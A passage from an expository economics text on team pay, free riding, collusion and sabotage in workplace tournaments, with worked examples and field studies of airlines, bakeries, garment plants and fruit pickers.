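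The workers can also collude against the owner. The pair receives 2 for each unit of output, so they gain by agreeing to work far too hard. If both double their effort and the help they give each other, each ends up with 1.25 after costs instead of 0.625, and the owner loses 2.5. The owner could limit this by capping the payments, but she would need to know roughly how much an honest team would produce.

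### Who can afford the fee

The fees and the swings in pay grow with the team. With ten workers, each would owe a fee of 11.25 and earn an average of 1.25 after paying it. If a bad season cut each worker's output by 1, total output would fall by 10, and so would each worker's pay. Each would then owe the owner 8.75 on average, despite having worked as hard as she should. Under equal shares, the same season would reduce each worker's pay by 1.

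Equal shares also average out luck that affects each worker separately. In the team of ten, the standard deviation of a worker's pay from this kind of luck is 0.18 under equal shares, 0.58 under a piece rate and 1.83 when each worker receives the full total.

Employees would balk at such sums, as they would at a large stake in a tournament. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, a survey of the theory, note that limited funds and dislike of risk cause much the same difficulty, because both restrict how far an employer can let pay vary. (The fee is cheap to charge when the workers are AI agents trained on a numerical score, since no money changes hands.)

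A bonus for reaching a target requires no payment from the workers. Leave luck out again and suppose the owner pays Lin and Zhao 1 each if the counter produces 2.5, and nothing otherwise. If Lin expects Zhao to do her part, she works, because falling short would lose her the bonus of 1 and save her effort worth at most 0.625 to her. But if she expects Zhao to do nothing, she does nothing too, because reaching the target alone would take effort worth 2.5 to her. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the workers can't tell from the scheme which one to expect.

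The threat also has to be believable. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, observes that once a team has missed its target, all the members would like to tear up the contract and share what they did produce. An outside owner who is due to receive that output will hold them to the contract, but she also gains when they miss the target. In the example, she keeps almost 2.5 instead of 0.5 if they fall just short, so she could easily afford to bribe one of them to slack off.

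Luck makes team targets even more expensive for the employer. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) studies an employer who penalizes the whole team when output falls below a threshold. The employer has to set the threshold and the penalty so that a member who shirks alone expects to lose by it. But a hard-working team can also miss the threshold through bad luck, so its members will want higher wages to make up for the undeserved penalties they expect.

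A single shirker is harder to spot in a larger team. In the worked example, someone who does nothing lowers output by 1.25, which is about 1.5 standard deviations of the total in a pair but only 0.7 in a team of ten. Rasmusen and Zenger show that a contract that deters shirking therefore costs more in a larger team, provided that a penalty hurts the worker more than it benefits the employer. If both sides were indifferent to risk and the penalty only moved money from one to the other, a mistaken penalty would waste nothing. Otherwise, they conclude, large teams have to either accept less effort and ability or test ability and monitor effort directly.

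### Punishing by lottery

Workers' dislike of risk makes the full-value scheme harder to use, but it can also let a team do without an outsider. Holmström's proof assumes that workers care only about their average pay. Rasmusen shows that if they dislike risk, they can sometimes divide everything they produce and still have good reason to work. Under his "scapegoat contract", the workers draw lots when output falls short, and the loser pays a fine that the others share. No money leaves the team, but the risk of being fined makes every worker worse off before the draw.

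In the worked example, suppose Lin and Zhao split the takings equally and Zhao does her full part. Lin gains 0.156 by easing off to effort of 0.5 and help of 0.125. The threat of a lottery over their pay deters her only if her dislike of the risk outweighs that gain. If that dislike equals half the variance of her pay, a coin toss in which the loser pays the winner 0.56 is just enough. If luck doesn't affect output, they would never have to toss the coin as long as both worked.

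Rasmusen proves that a contract dividing all the output among the workers can deter shirking if they can pay large enough fines or dislike risk strongly enough. In the harshest version, the "massacre" contract, everyone except one randomly chosen member pays the fine, and that member receives all the money. This is the riskiest lottery the team can hold, so it deters shirking whenever any such contract can.

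The team might still call off the lottery, because before the draw every member would prefer an ordinary split. Rasmusen suggests holding the lottery after everyone has worked but before anyone knows the output. A member who has done her part has nothing to fear from it, so anyone who objects must have shirked. His model leaves out luck, though. At a real counter, the takings would often fall short even when everyone had worked, and colleagues would have to fine one another for a slow month.

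### Pressure from colleagues

Most teams use neither outsiders nor lotteries of this kind. Kandel and Lazear (1992), in *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, observe that free riding should wipe out the effect of profit sharing in a company of any size. They ask how shame, guilt, norms, empathy and mutual monitoring might preserve that effect.

Disapproval that a worker can avoid by working harder acts like extra pay for effort. To bring effort up to 1 in the worked example, avoiding it has to be worth 0.5 per unit of effort in a pair and 0.9 in a team of ten, because the worker's share of the output provides only the other 0.5 or 0.1. Guilt can motivate effort even if nobody is watching. Shame requires colleagues who can see who is slacking, which is easier at a shared counter than in a large office. Kandel and Lazear also use peer pressure to explain why people in similar occupations so often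 form partnerships. A lawyer, for instance, can judge another lawyer's work better than an accountant could.

Empathy has the same effect. Suppose Lin counts each unit of a colleague's pay as worth half a unit of her own. Her effort then rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in a pair, and from 0.1 to 0.55 in a team of ten, where nine other people benefit from her work instead of one. A large team would therefore gain more from this degree of empathy than a small one, though people are less likely to feel it towards nine colleagues than towards one.

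Team pay gives colleagues a financial reason to press each other to work, because each of them earns less when another slacks. On a flat wage, Zhao loses nothing if Lin slacks, and in a tournament he would gain. On the fruit farm described earlier, pickers held back when their friends could see them, because hard work lowered the friends' pay. Under team pay, hard work would raise the friends' pay, so concern for friends should make people work harder.

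Teammates have less reason to monitor each other as the team grows. If Lin is one of ten, a colleague who spends time watching her receives only a tenth of what she adds as a result, so people can free ride on the monitoring as well as on the work. Pressure from colleagues may also make someone produce more but enjoy the job less, which output figures don't show.

In a computer-based laboratory experiment that created a virtual workplace, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Rassenti found that free riding was pervasive under team pay, as Holmström's theory predicts. They then introduced a very weak form of monitoring, in which participants were anonymous and could neither meet nor threaten one another, and reported strong evidence that peer pressure may resolve the problem. These conditions make fear of confrontation a less likely explanation. The result fits with other laboratory and field studies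 in which team pay worked better than the theory of free riding suggests.

### When the team stays together

Colleagues who work together for a long time can also discipline one another through their own work. Suppose Lin and Zhao divide the takings equally and agree to choose the best levels of effort and help. Each then gets 0.625 a round. If Lin secretly eases off, she gets 0.781 that round. Once Zhao finds out, both go back to free riding and get 0.469 in every later round. She gains 0.156 once and then loses 0.156 a round, so with $\delta$ again the weight on the next round, the agreement holds if

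$$0.156 \le 0.156\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta \ge 0.5.$$

In this example, the same weight on the future is enough for a team of any size, because the temptation to slack and the loss if the agreement collapses grow at the same rate. This result depends partly on the cost formula. Rasmusen and Zenger describe a model by Bendor and Mookherjee in which, for a given weight on the future, cooperation becomes impossible above a certain group size.

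The agreement also requires that Lin and Zhao can each see how hard the other works. If they know only the counter's total, they can prove that one of them cut her effort by 0.1 only about once in 800 rounds, when both also have almost the worst possible luck. They would have to suspect each other after every poor month, and would sometimes stop cooperating when neither had done anything wrong. Even with proof, Zhao might not carry out the threat, since returning to free riding would lower his own payoff by 0.156 a round too. If Lin expects him to forgive her, she has less reason to keep the agreement.

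An employer can take these agreements into account when setting pay. Che and Yoo (2001), in *Optimal Incentives for Teams*, argue that theories of pay usually make the unrealistic assumption that employment is a single transaction, so their predictions don't match practice in many workplaces. In their model, team members interact repeatedly and give one another reasons to work that the employer would otherwise have to pay for. The employer may then do best with modest rewards based on the group's results, even though such rewards would lead to free riding if the team members interacted only once.

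Group pay can be better than individual pay even when the employer can measure each person's results. In *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives*, Arya, Fellingham and Glover give an example with two managers whose results are unrelated, so the employer can't learn about one manager's effort from the other's results. The employer still does best to make each manager's pay depend on both results. Each manager then has a reason to watch the other and can punish slacking by slacking in return, whereas managers paid only for their own results would not care what the other did.

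The conditions that sustain a team agreement also sustain collusion in a tournament. At the best prize spread, Lin and Zhao could sustain a pact to do nothing if they gave the next round a weight of 0.42, close to the 0.5 that the team agreement requires. Fleckinger and colleagues conclude more generally that collective pay has the advantage when workers can observe one another's efforts or will keep working together. An employer who expects her staff to cooperate anyway should choose a scheme under which their cooperation raises output.

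### How sabotage can return

In a long job, an employer often adjusts pay as she learns who is good at it, so workers don't always know their future shares in advance. Suppose the store splits the takings equally this year but plans to base next year's shares on how able each salesperson appears. Each extra unit Zhao produces earns Lin 0.5 this year. If it also shifts more than 0.5 in pay from her to Zhao next year, she is better off hindering him than helping him.

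*Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2008) analyses two workers on a project that either succeeds or fails. The owner pays them only if it succeeds. Before they start, each can make the other's work easier or harder, within limits and without losing anything herself. If the owner has already fixed the payments, each helps the other as much as possible, because both want the project to succeed. But if the owner sets the payments afterwards, each makes the other's work as hard as possible. When a worker's colleague is less productive, the owner can raise the chance of success more cheaply by paying her to work harder, so he offers her more.

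In one of their examples, each worker has little to gain from sabotage. The project is worth 4 if it succeeds, and each worker's cost parameter ranges from 8, if the other helps fully, to 10, if the other sabotages fully. When both are at 8, each earns 0.347 after costs. If one worker pushes the other's cost parameter up to 10, her own earnings rise to 0.351 and the victim's fall to 0.319. Both have the same incentive to do this, so both end up at 10 and each earns 0.322.

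The owner can prevent this by promising to pay the two equally. She doesn't have to fix the amount in advance, so she can still change it as conditions change. Neither worker can then use sabotage to get paid more than her colleague, and sabotage makes the project less likely to succeed. In the example, a worker who raised her colleague's cost to 10 would reduce her own earnings from 0.347 to 0.333. Both therefore help, and the owner's expected profit is nearly 8% higher than without the promise. If sabotage could double the workers' costs, the gain would be about 26%.

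These results depend on sabotage having no downside for the saboteur. A gain of 0.004 is about 1% of a worker's earnings, so a little effort, guilt or fear of discovery would outweigh it. Bose and colleagues accept that workers might do less damage if sabotage had a downside, but they expect equal pay to remain useful when the downside is small. The mechanism is most plausible where harm takes no effort, as in their example of scientists developing a drug, who can keep findings from a colleague or fail to help recruit an assistant whose skills would suit that colleague's work.

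The promise of equal pay is also unnecessary when the workers depend on each other enough. If one worker's contribution makes the other's more valuable, sabotaging a colleague makes the saboteur's own work less productive. In one example, once this effect is strong enough, neither worker sabotages the other even without the promise, and the owner does better by staying free to pay them differently. Sabotage becomes more attractive when one worker's contribution can replace the other's.

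Equal pay can leave the more able worker worse off. In one example, her costs are about a fifth lower than the other worker's, and neither can do much to change the other's costs. Promising equal pay raises the owner's profit slightly and lowers the more able worker's earnings by 4%, from 0.348 to 0.334. She receives more help, but not enough to make up for losing her higher payment.

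## What happened when firms paid by team?

The theory of free riding predicts that in a team of seven that splits its pay equally, a selfish worker puts in about a seventh of the effort that would be best for the team. Switching to team pay should therefore make people work slightly harder if they used to earn a flat wage, and much less if they used to earn an individual piece rate.

### A bonus shared by 35,000 people

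In February 1995 Continental Airlines promised each of its 35,000 hourly employees a bonus in any month the company met a single firm-wide goal. Five airlines ran schemes like this between 1995 and 2009. They paid each employee $65 to $100 when the airline finished at or near the top of the US government's punctuality ranking.

Suppose a baggage handler who hurries raises the chance that all 35,000 employees get a $65 monthly bonus by 0.1 percentage points, which is a generous assumption. Her effort earns her an average of 6.5 cents a month, but it earns the whole workforce about $2,275. A worker who thought only of her own pay would ignore the bonus.

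*Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines* (Knez and Simester, 2001) presents evidence that the scheme raised performance anyway, and departure delays fell. Their working paper (2000) compared how performance changed at airports where workers were eligible for the bonus and at airports where they weren't. This removes the effect of anything that happened to the whole airline, but the two groups of airports may have differed in other ways. Knez and Simester also didn't investigate whether staff gamed the ranking.

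Their explanation is mutual monitoring. Continental's employees worked in autonomous groups, so the people loading a plane could see who was slow. But people can also leave the monitoring to others, and someone who tells a slow loader to hurry earns only a few cents by it. With so little at stake, people will monitor each other only if it takes almost no effort or they have other reasons to do it, such as pride or annoyance at having to do a coworker's share. The bonus may also have helped just by making the company's priority clear.

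### Half the bakeries in a chain

The best test of a team bonus comes from a German chain of 193 bakery shops that was losing customers to the discount supermarkets Aldi and Lidl. Some of its managers had considered a team bonus before and rejected it because they expected free riding. For *Team Incentives and Performance* (2015), Friebel, Heinz and colleagues persuaded the firm to try one in half its shops from April to June 2014. They ranked the shops by predicted sales, paired neighbours in the ranking and randomly chose one shop from each pair to get the bonus. The one unpaired shop also got it, which made 97 shops with the bonus and 96 without.

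Sales staff had previously earned only a fixed hourly wage. Under the new scheme, a shop that reached its monthly sales target received €100, plus €50 for each percentage point above the target, up to €300. The eligible staff shared the money according to their hours.

The bonus gave each employee only a weak incentive. In an average shop, an extra percentage point of sales was worth about €270, of which roughly €150 was profit before the cost of the bonus. With five eligible employees, each would get about €10, so someone who brought in all the extra sales alone would receive about a fifteenth of that profit.

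Sales still rose by about 3% compared with the other shops. That doesn't refute the theory of free riding, because nobody knows how much employees minded the extra effort. If they barely minded working a little faster, even selfish employees might have done it for €10.

In a shop twice the size of another, each percentage point requires twice as many extra sales and twice as many people share the €50, so each worker's reward for an extra euro of sales is a quarter as large. Yet Friebel and colleagues found that the effect was, if anything, stronger in large shops, where simple free riding would predict a much weaker one. Large shops may differ from small ones in other ways, although the researchers checked that town size didn't explain the result.

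### Work that interlocks

Employees apparently served more people rather than selling more to each one. Customer visits rose by 2.7%, while spending per visit hardly changed. The researchers also sent assistants posing as customers to 140 shops. Staff asked these visitors whether they wanted anything else in 79% of the shops with the bonus and 72% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance.

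In interviews, shop assistants said they could do this by helping one another. A queue moves faster if one person works the till while another hands over the bread. Staff on a quiet shift can make sandwiches for the busy shift that follows. The bonus raised sales by 5.5% in large towns and 3.8% in medium-sized ones, but had no effect in villages. Friebel and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that shorter queues matter most where customers are in a hurry and have other shops nearby, but they didn't measure the queues.

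When jobs interlock like this, free riding can disappear. Suppose Lin works the till and Zhao fetches the goods, and output is twice the lower of their two efforts. Lin gets half the output, so her pay equals the lower effort. If Zhao's effort is 1, Lin earns a full unit of pay for each unit of effort up to 1 and nothing for any beyond that, so her best effort is also 1. The same is true of ten workers in ten linked jobs, because anyone who slows down holds up the whole team, and her own pay falls by the full value of the effort she withholds.

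But if Zhao does very little, Lin gains nothing by doing more than Zhao. Linked jobs therefore allow a team to work well when pay is shared equally, but they can also lead everyone to do badly.

The bakeries provide some evidence of this. About 30% of the staff had "mini-jobs", in which they could earn up to €450 a month tax-free. A bonus could have pushed them over the limit and made them worse off, so the firm excluded them from the scheme. The effect of the bonus dropped to zero in the half of the shops that relied most on mini-jobbers. If the staff's efforts simply added up, the effect should have shrunk only in proportion to the hours worked by people who couldn't receive the bonus.

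This result also suggests that pressure from colleagues has limits. Employees who could earn the bonus had a reason to press the mini-jobbers, who couldn't earn it, to work faster. They also worked close enough to see them, but apparently couldn't get them to speed up. Friebel and colleagues (2017) conclude in the published version that peer pressure had limited success in overcoming free riding. However, pressing someone who will get none of the money is harder than pressing someone who will share it, so pressure may still have worked among the eligible staff. Shops with many mini-jobbers may also have responded less for reasons unrelated to the bonus rules.

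### Was it only new?

A new scheme can raise output for a while just because people pay attention to it. In the bakeries, the effect was 2.9% in April, 3.7% in May and 2.9% in June, with no sign of fading. The firm then extended the bonus to every shop, and over the following six months the two groups' sales converged.

Friebel and colleagues take the convergence as a sign that the effect lasted, but sales would also have converged if the bonus had stopped working everywhere. Their better evidence is that the shops that joined later sold about 4% more from August to December than expected from past trends. That estimate depends on the trend having stayed the same.

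The gain came from the same kind of people working differently, not from a change in staff. Headquarters assigns employees to the shops, and the bonus changed neither the mix of employees nor turnover.

The scheme was also profitable. Over the three months, the extra sales brought in about €134,000, while the team bonuses, higher bonuses for managers and setup costs came to about €88,000. *Promoting Team Spirit with Bonus Payments*, Büsser's interview about the study, concludes more cautiously that a team bonus offers limited help where structures and market conditions are unfavourable.

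### When the best workers joined first

The bakery staff could only gain from the bonus because they kept their fixed wage. Replacing individual piece rates with team pay is a harder test, because the theory predicts a large loss of effort. In *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003) studied a garment plant that made this change over three years and found that productivity rose by 14% on average.

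The most productive workers tended to join the teams first, even though many of them lost money by doing so. Suppose Lin sews 12 garments an hour and joins six people who each sew 10. Her equal share is about 10.3 garments, so her pay falls by 14%. The team would have to become about 17% more productive for her to break even. If people cared only about pay, the slow workers would be the most eager to join. Hamilton and colleagues infer that the fast workers got something else out of teamwork, such as enjoyment.

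The early volunteers were unusually productive, so comparing them with workers still on individual piece rates would make team pay look better than it was. The plant's records of each worker's output help separate the effect of the teams from the ability of the people who joined them. *Diversity and Productivity in Production Teams* also uses records from a garment plant that moved to group piece rates over three years, and examines how differences among teammates affect output. Differences in ability should raise a team's output if its members learn from one another and collaborate, but demographic differences may make learning and peer pressure less effective.

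Hamilton and colleagues found that, among teams with the same average ability, those with a wider range of abilities produced more. This fits the idea that fast workers taught slow ones, since team pay gave them a reason to. Bargaining could have the same effect, because a fast worker may be able to insist that the others speed up.

Help could explain the whole gain only if it demanded very little of the helper. In the worked example, a team of seven could match its output under the piece rate only if helping was at most a sixth as demanding as the same amount of effort on one's own work. Sharing sewing techniques may meet this condition, since a tip that takes a minute to give can save a teammate time all year.

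The gains were largest in the first teams and shrank as more people joined. The early volunteers may have been the best suited to teamwork, in which case the average gain is weak evidence of what would happen if a firm moved everyone to team pay at once. The plant also reorganized the work when it changed the pay, so the 14% gain isn't the effect of pay alone. Friebel and colleagues note that many studies of team pay have this problem, which the bakery experiment avoided because the staff already worked in teams.

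### Fruit pickers who left their friends

Letting workers choose their own teammates can also lower output. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul ran an experiment in 2005 on the fruit farm where they had earlier studied relative pay (*Team Incentives*, 2012). Pickers now worked in teams of five. The farm paid each team by the kilogram, and the members split the money equally. Pickers could form new teams once a week, but all five members had to agree, and anyone left without a team couldn't work that week.

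A picker had reason to want fast teammates, who raised her pay, and friends, who were pleasant company and perhaps less likely to free ride. On 4 August the farm began posting a daily chart of every team's productivity. On 2 September it added a weekly prize for the most productive team on each site and for each type of fruit. The prize was worth between 5% and 22% of average weekly earnings, depending on a team's chance of winning.

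The rankings lowered average productivity by 14%. Adding the prizes then raised it by 24%, to roughly 7% above its original level. After both changes, pickers were less likely to team up with friends and more likely to choose people of similar ability.

Bandiera and colleagues explain the opposite results with a model in which pairs of workers share their pay equally. A worker puts in more effort if her partner is a friend, because she cares about the friend's pay. Write $p$ for the reward per unit of output, $\theta$ for her ability and $\pi$ for the weight she puts on her partner's pay, which is zero if they aren't friends. Her best effort is

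$$e = \frac{p(1+\pi)\theta}{2}.$$

A stronger reward makes a worker try harder with the same partner. But it also makes a fast partner more valuable, so able workers may leave their slower friends. If they do, workers stop caring about their partners' pay, and overall effort rises only if the new reward is more than $1+\pi$ times the old one, where $\pi$ is the weight a worker gives a friend's pay relative to her own.

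For example, suppose two strong pickers are twice as able as two weak ones, and each strong picker has a weak friend. Let $\pi$ be 0.2 between friends, and suppose the company of a friend is worth 0.5. The model then gives the following results:

| Reward per unit | Partners | Output of each pair | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friends | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| 1.15 | Similar ability | 4.6 and 1.15 | 5.75 |
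| 1.5 | Similar ability | 6 and 1.5 | 7.5 |

The small increase is enough to separate the friends, but it doesn't make up for the effort lost when they separate. In this account, the prizes worked like the large increase, and the rankings worked like the small one because people care about their standing.

The pattern across teams fits this well. The rankings reduced productivity only in roughly the least productive 40% of teams. The prizes had no effect on the bottom 30% and raised productivity at the top. Compared with the original scheme, rankings and prizes together lowered productivity in the bottom tenth of teams and raised it in the top half.

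Bandiera and colleagues also looked at teams whose members stayed together, to separate effort from the choice of teammates. The rankings had no effect on these teams' productivity, which suggests that the 14% loss came mainly from people changing teams. The prizes raised their productivity by 25%. The lack of effect from rankings fits the model less well, because intact teams should have worked harder if rankings strengthened the reward for output. Perhaps status mattered enough to change whom people worked with but not how fast they picked. Teams that chose to stay together may also have been unusual.

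Every team faced each change at the same time, so the researchers compared results with earlier weeks rather than with teams that kept the old scheme. They chose this design because pickers would otherwise have seen what other teams were getting and might have reacted. In the three previous years, productivity didn't shift systematically on either date, so the time of year is unlikely to explain the results. The experiment can't show whether team pay was better than individual pay, because the farm paid by team throughout.

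*Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers* (Freeman, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which output depended in a similar way on how a group divided its earnings. Participants worked on separate tasks, and part of their pay depended on the team's output. Those who shared this money equally were more productive than those who competed for all of it. This fits the theory of unequal contestants, since people who expect to lose have little reason to try. Equal shares can therefore lead to higher output than a badly designed tournament, even when workers' tasks don't depend on one another.

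### Where free riding appears

The clearest field evidence of free riding comes from the fruit farm, although the researchers inferred it from output and didn't observe individual effort. Each picker worked on her own row, so a slow one didn't hold up the others, and she lost only a fifth of the pay for the fruit she failed to pick. Being able to see one another apparently didn't stop pickers from free riding once friends had separated. Seeing a slow colleague may not help much if nobody feels able to say anything, and in a survey, fewer workers said they pushed their teammates or gave them instructions during the prize period than under the original scheme.

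The effect of effort that coworkers can't see is harder to judge from these firms, because most of their employees worked within sight of one another. The best evidence is still the laboratory study by Corgnet and colleagues, in which even weak monitoring seemed to reduce free riding. Team pay may work less well among people who work from home or whose work outsiders can't easily assess.

Group size alone predicts effort less well than the formula suggests. The larger bakeries didn't respond less to team pay than the small ones, and a bonus shared by 35,000 people seems to have improved an airline's performance. But the airline's employees worked in small groups, and a late bag or a missing crew member can delay a whole flight. The formula's prediction of almost no effort is more likely to hold in a large group whose members work separately and can't see one another, but none of these field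 studies tested such a group.

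## Which pay designs limit sabotage without losing effort?

A narrower prize spread reduces sabotage, but it also reduces effort. To limit sabotage without losing effort, an employer can make sabotage harder, make it less useful to the saboteur, or base pay on something other than rank.

### Making sabotage harder

In the worked example, sabotage is four times as taxing for a worker as the same amount of effort. Suppose the store locks the testers away and checks the stockroom records, and these measures raise this to nine times. The best prize spread then rises from 1.2 to 1.6, effort rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and sabotage falls from 0.15 to 0.09. The surplus rises from 0.225 to 0.356, still below the 0.5 that a piece rate would produce.

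Penalties have a similar effect. The heaviest available is often the loss of the saboteur's prize. Suppose the winner gets 2 and the loser nothing, and the store has a fixed chance of catching a saboteur, however little harm she does. If Zhao is honest, Lin gains from sabotage only if that chance is below about 10%, because she risks the whole prize for a modest increase in her chance of winning. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite Curry and Mongrain's (2009) model of cheating, in which giving the confiscated prize to another contestant helps deter cheating. An honest worker can then win if the store catches her rival, a chance she would risk losing by cheating too.

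People do seem to respond to penalties, since judo contestants committed more offences once the first one went unpunished. But a store can seldom prove that Lin kept quiet on purpose. If it takes away prizes on weak evidence, employees can also sabotage rivals by falsely accusing them.

Lazear suggested placing contestants in different locations, but distance makes help harder as well as sabotage. If help also became nine times as costly as effort, the highest surplus any scheme could produce would fall from 0.625 to 0.556, and the surplus from a pair on equal shares would fall from 0.469 to 0.417. Workers in different towns also have fewer shocks in common, so comparing them removes less of the effect of luck.

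Contestants may limit some sabotage themselves. In the laboratory experiments that Chowdhury and Gürtler review, people retaliated against saboteurs, and the threat of retaliation deterred sabotage. This works only if victims know who harmed them and meet that person again, conditions that also make it easier for Lin and Zhao to agree not to compete. Retaliation can also provoke more retaliation. An employer could instead try to hire people who dislike harming others, but that trait is hard to observe, and Lazear notes that people have no reason to sort themselves into the contests meant for them.

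### Adding rivals

When Lin harms one of several rivals, she also helps the others. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, concludes from a model of lobbying that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, meaning that it matters mainly when few people compete.

In the worked example, Lin raises her chance of winning by about 5 percentage points if she adds 0.1 to her own output, whether she has one, two or three rivals. Taking 0.1 off one rival's output raises her chance by about 5 points if she has one rival, 2.4 points if she has two and 1.5 points if she has three.

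How much a larger field helps depends on what it takes to harm several people:

- If only the total amount of sabotage matters to the saboteur's costs, each worker's total falls from 0.15 with one rival to 0.05 with three. At a spread of 1.2, effort stays at 0.6 and the surplus per worker rises from 0.225 to 0.365.
- If sabotaging each rival has its own separate cost, Lin does less to each but has more of them to harm. Her total stays at 0.15.
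- If one act harms everyone at once, as when Lin hides testers that the whole floor uses, a larger field makes things worse. With two rivals instead of one, each worker loses 0.3 to sabotage and the surplus falls to 0.075.

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2008), in *How many winners are good to have?*, varied the number of contestants and found virtually no effect on behaviour. As Chowdhury and Gürtler point out, each act of sabotage in that experiment reduced the output of all the saboteur's opponents, so no rival benefited from harm to another. The result agrees with Harbring and Irlenbusch's model, which predicted no effect, but it doesn't test Konrad's argument, whose main support is still theoretical.

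Adding contestants can also discourage people. With five contestants in the worked example, the store would have to cut the spread to just under 1, because at 1.2 each would do better by working less hard.

### Adding a rival nobody can reach

Chen, who had earlier modeled sabotage in promotion contests, argued in 2005 that a firm should consider outside candidates if its own employees perform poorly. Employees can't sabotage an outsider, so they can only beat one by working.

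Suppose the store will hire an outsider, exactly as good as the average insider, unless Lin or Zhao does better. At a spread of 1.2, Lin and Zhao still choose effort of 0.6, but each halves her sabotage to 0.075, because harming the other now helps her only if she also beats the outsider. Each insider's chance of promotion falls from 50% to 37.5%, so the store may have to pay them more to keep them.

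An outsider also makes collusion less attractive. If Lin and Zhao both did nothing, the outsider would probably get the job, and each would expect 0.251, less than the 0.259 she gets by competing. They could still gain by agreeing to stop the sabotage and cut their effort to about 0.35.

The outsider is safe only until she starts work, when she becomes as easy to harm as any other new employee.

### Hiding who is ahead

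Saboteurs often target the leader, so an employer can try to hide who is ahead. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe an experiment by Gürtler and colleagues (2013) on three-person contests with several rounds. Contestants sabotaged the leader most heavily in the final round, and they worked less in the early rounds because they expected this. Early effort rose when the experimenters kept interim results secret.

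Under this policy, contestants still gain by harming somebody, but they can't tell who is most worth harming. If Lin and Zhao agree to work less hard, secrecy also makes it harder for each to check that the other is keeping the agreement. But people lose feedback that can motivate them even on a flat wage, as it did in the French experiment on status.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain in a repeated contest, because everyone knows who won last time. An employer can occasionally bring in new contestants of unknown ability, which makes the favourite less obvious.

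Evening up an unequal contest can increase sabotage. In some British horse races, better horses carry extra weight. Brown and Chowdhury (2014) found that this made the favourite less likely to win but led jockeys to interfere with other horses more often. Leaving a contest unequal reduces sabotage, but it also reduces effort, much as a smaller prize would.

### Punishing only the last place

Rewarding everyone except the worst performer shifts the target of sabotage from the most able contestant to the least able but doesn't end the sabotage. With three equally able contestants in the worked example, a penalty of 1.2 for finishing last produces the same effort and sabotage as a bonus of 1.2 for finishing first.

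In large groups, a penalty for last place keeps everyone working. Someone who eases off in a contest for first place soon has so little chance of winning that she loses little by easing off further. If the store penalizes last place instead, easing off further keeps raising her risk of the penalty. But if the workers can't afford a fine, the store has to pay the full reward to everyone except the person in last place. With three contestants, it pays two rewards of 1.2 rather than a single one.

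### Paying against a fixed standard

Suppose the store pays Lin a bonus of 2 whenever her own output is above 1. Her best effort is 1, as in a tournament with a spread of 2, but she gains nothing by harming Zhao. The surplus is 0.5. However, she has no reason to help Zhao, and the store must measure what each of them sells.

This scheme is vulnerable to luck that affects everyone. Suppose a good season adds 1 to Lin's output, a bad season subtracts 1, and she must choose her effort before she knows which is coming. In a bad season the target is out of reach, so effort can earn her the bonus only in a good one, and her best effort falls to 0.5. The store could restore it to 1 by doubling the bonus. But she would then receive 4 in every good season and nothing in every bad one, so her pay would have four times the variance it has in a tournament.

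If the store uses her colleagues' average output to adjust Lin's target for the season, she again gains when they do badly. With 20 colleagues in the average, reducing one person's output by a unit lowers her target by only 0.05 units, so the temptation is small. The store could remove the temptation entirely by adjusting for something the staff can't affect, such as the number of people who walk into the shop.

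### Letting teams compete

Competition between teams gives people a reason to help their teammates, but also to harm their opponents. Suppose Lin and Zhao compete as a pair against two salespeople at the next counter, and each member of the winning pair gets a prize. Each worker can help her teammate and sabotage one opponent. The best prize spread is 2, which leads to effort of 0.67, help of 0.17 and sabotage of 0.17. The surplus is 0.333, compared with 0.225 in the best contest between two individuals.

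The result improves if opposing teams work far apart while teammates stay together. If sabotaging the other team is nine times as costly as effort, and helping a teammate is still four times as costly, the surplus reaches 0.48. This arrangement avoids the main problem with separating individual contestants, because people who need to help one another still work side by side.

As teams grow, each member has less influence on who wins, so free riding returns. In teams of ten, the prize spread would have to be about 4.3 to keep effort at 0.67. Two teams can also agree to put in less effort, although more people would have to keep the agreement. Prizes for the best team raised productivity on the fruit farm described earlier, where pickers' friendships also influenced the outcome.

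### A small prize on top of team pay

A store that knows only the pair's total sales and who sold more can combine team pay with a small tournament. Suppose Lin and Zhao split their output equally, and the winner also receives 0.6 more than the loser. A unit of Lin's own output brings her 0.5 through her share and 0.3 through her better chance of the prize, so her effort is 0.8. A unit of Zhao's output brings Lin 0.5 through her share but costs her 0.3 in expected prize money. Her net gain is 0.2, so she helps Zhao a little (0.05) and doesn't sabotage.

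The surplus is 0.525, higher than under equal shares alone (0.469) or a piece rate (0.5). If the store can measure individual sales, it can get the same result without a contest by paying each worker 60% of what she sells and dividing the rest equally.

At a prize spread of 1, people no longer have a reason to help each other, and above 1 sabotage returns. Basing shares on performance is also risky. Bose and colleagues cite a model by Beviá and Corchón (2006) in which people spend less time sabotaging one another if their shares depend less on their individual contributions.

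### When important work can't be measured

All these schemes assume that someone can measure or at least rank what matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why a flat wage may be best when no one can. Paying for one task makes people work harder at it but draws their attention away from other tasks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are willing to work up to some limit without extra pay, that effort spent on finishing on time is as tiring as effort spent on care, and that the renovation is worthless if the builder takes no care.

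On a fixed fee, the builder works up to his limit and is willing to divide his time however the owner likes. Any bonus for speed makes him spend all his time on speed, which makes the job worthless. A penalty for speed would have the opposite effect, and he would also work less. So a fixed fee is best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

The conclusion is this strong only because the assumptions are extreme. If the two tasks compete less directly, the owner should weaken the incentive instead of removing it. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula comes to

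$$\text{best rate of pay} = B_1 - d B_2,$$

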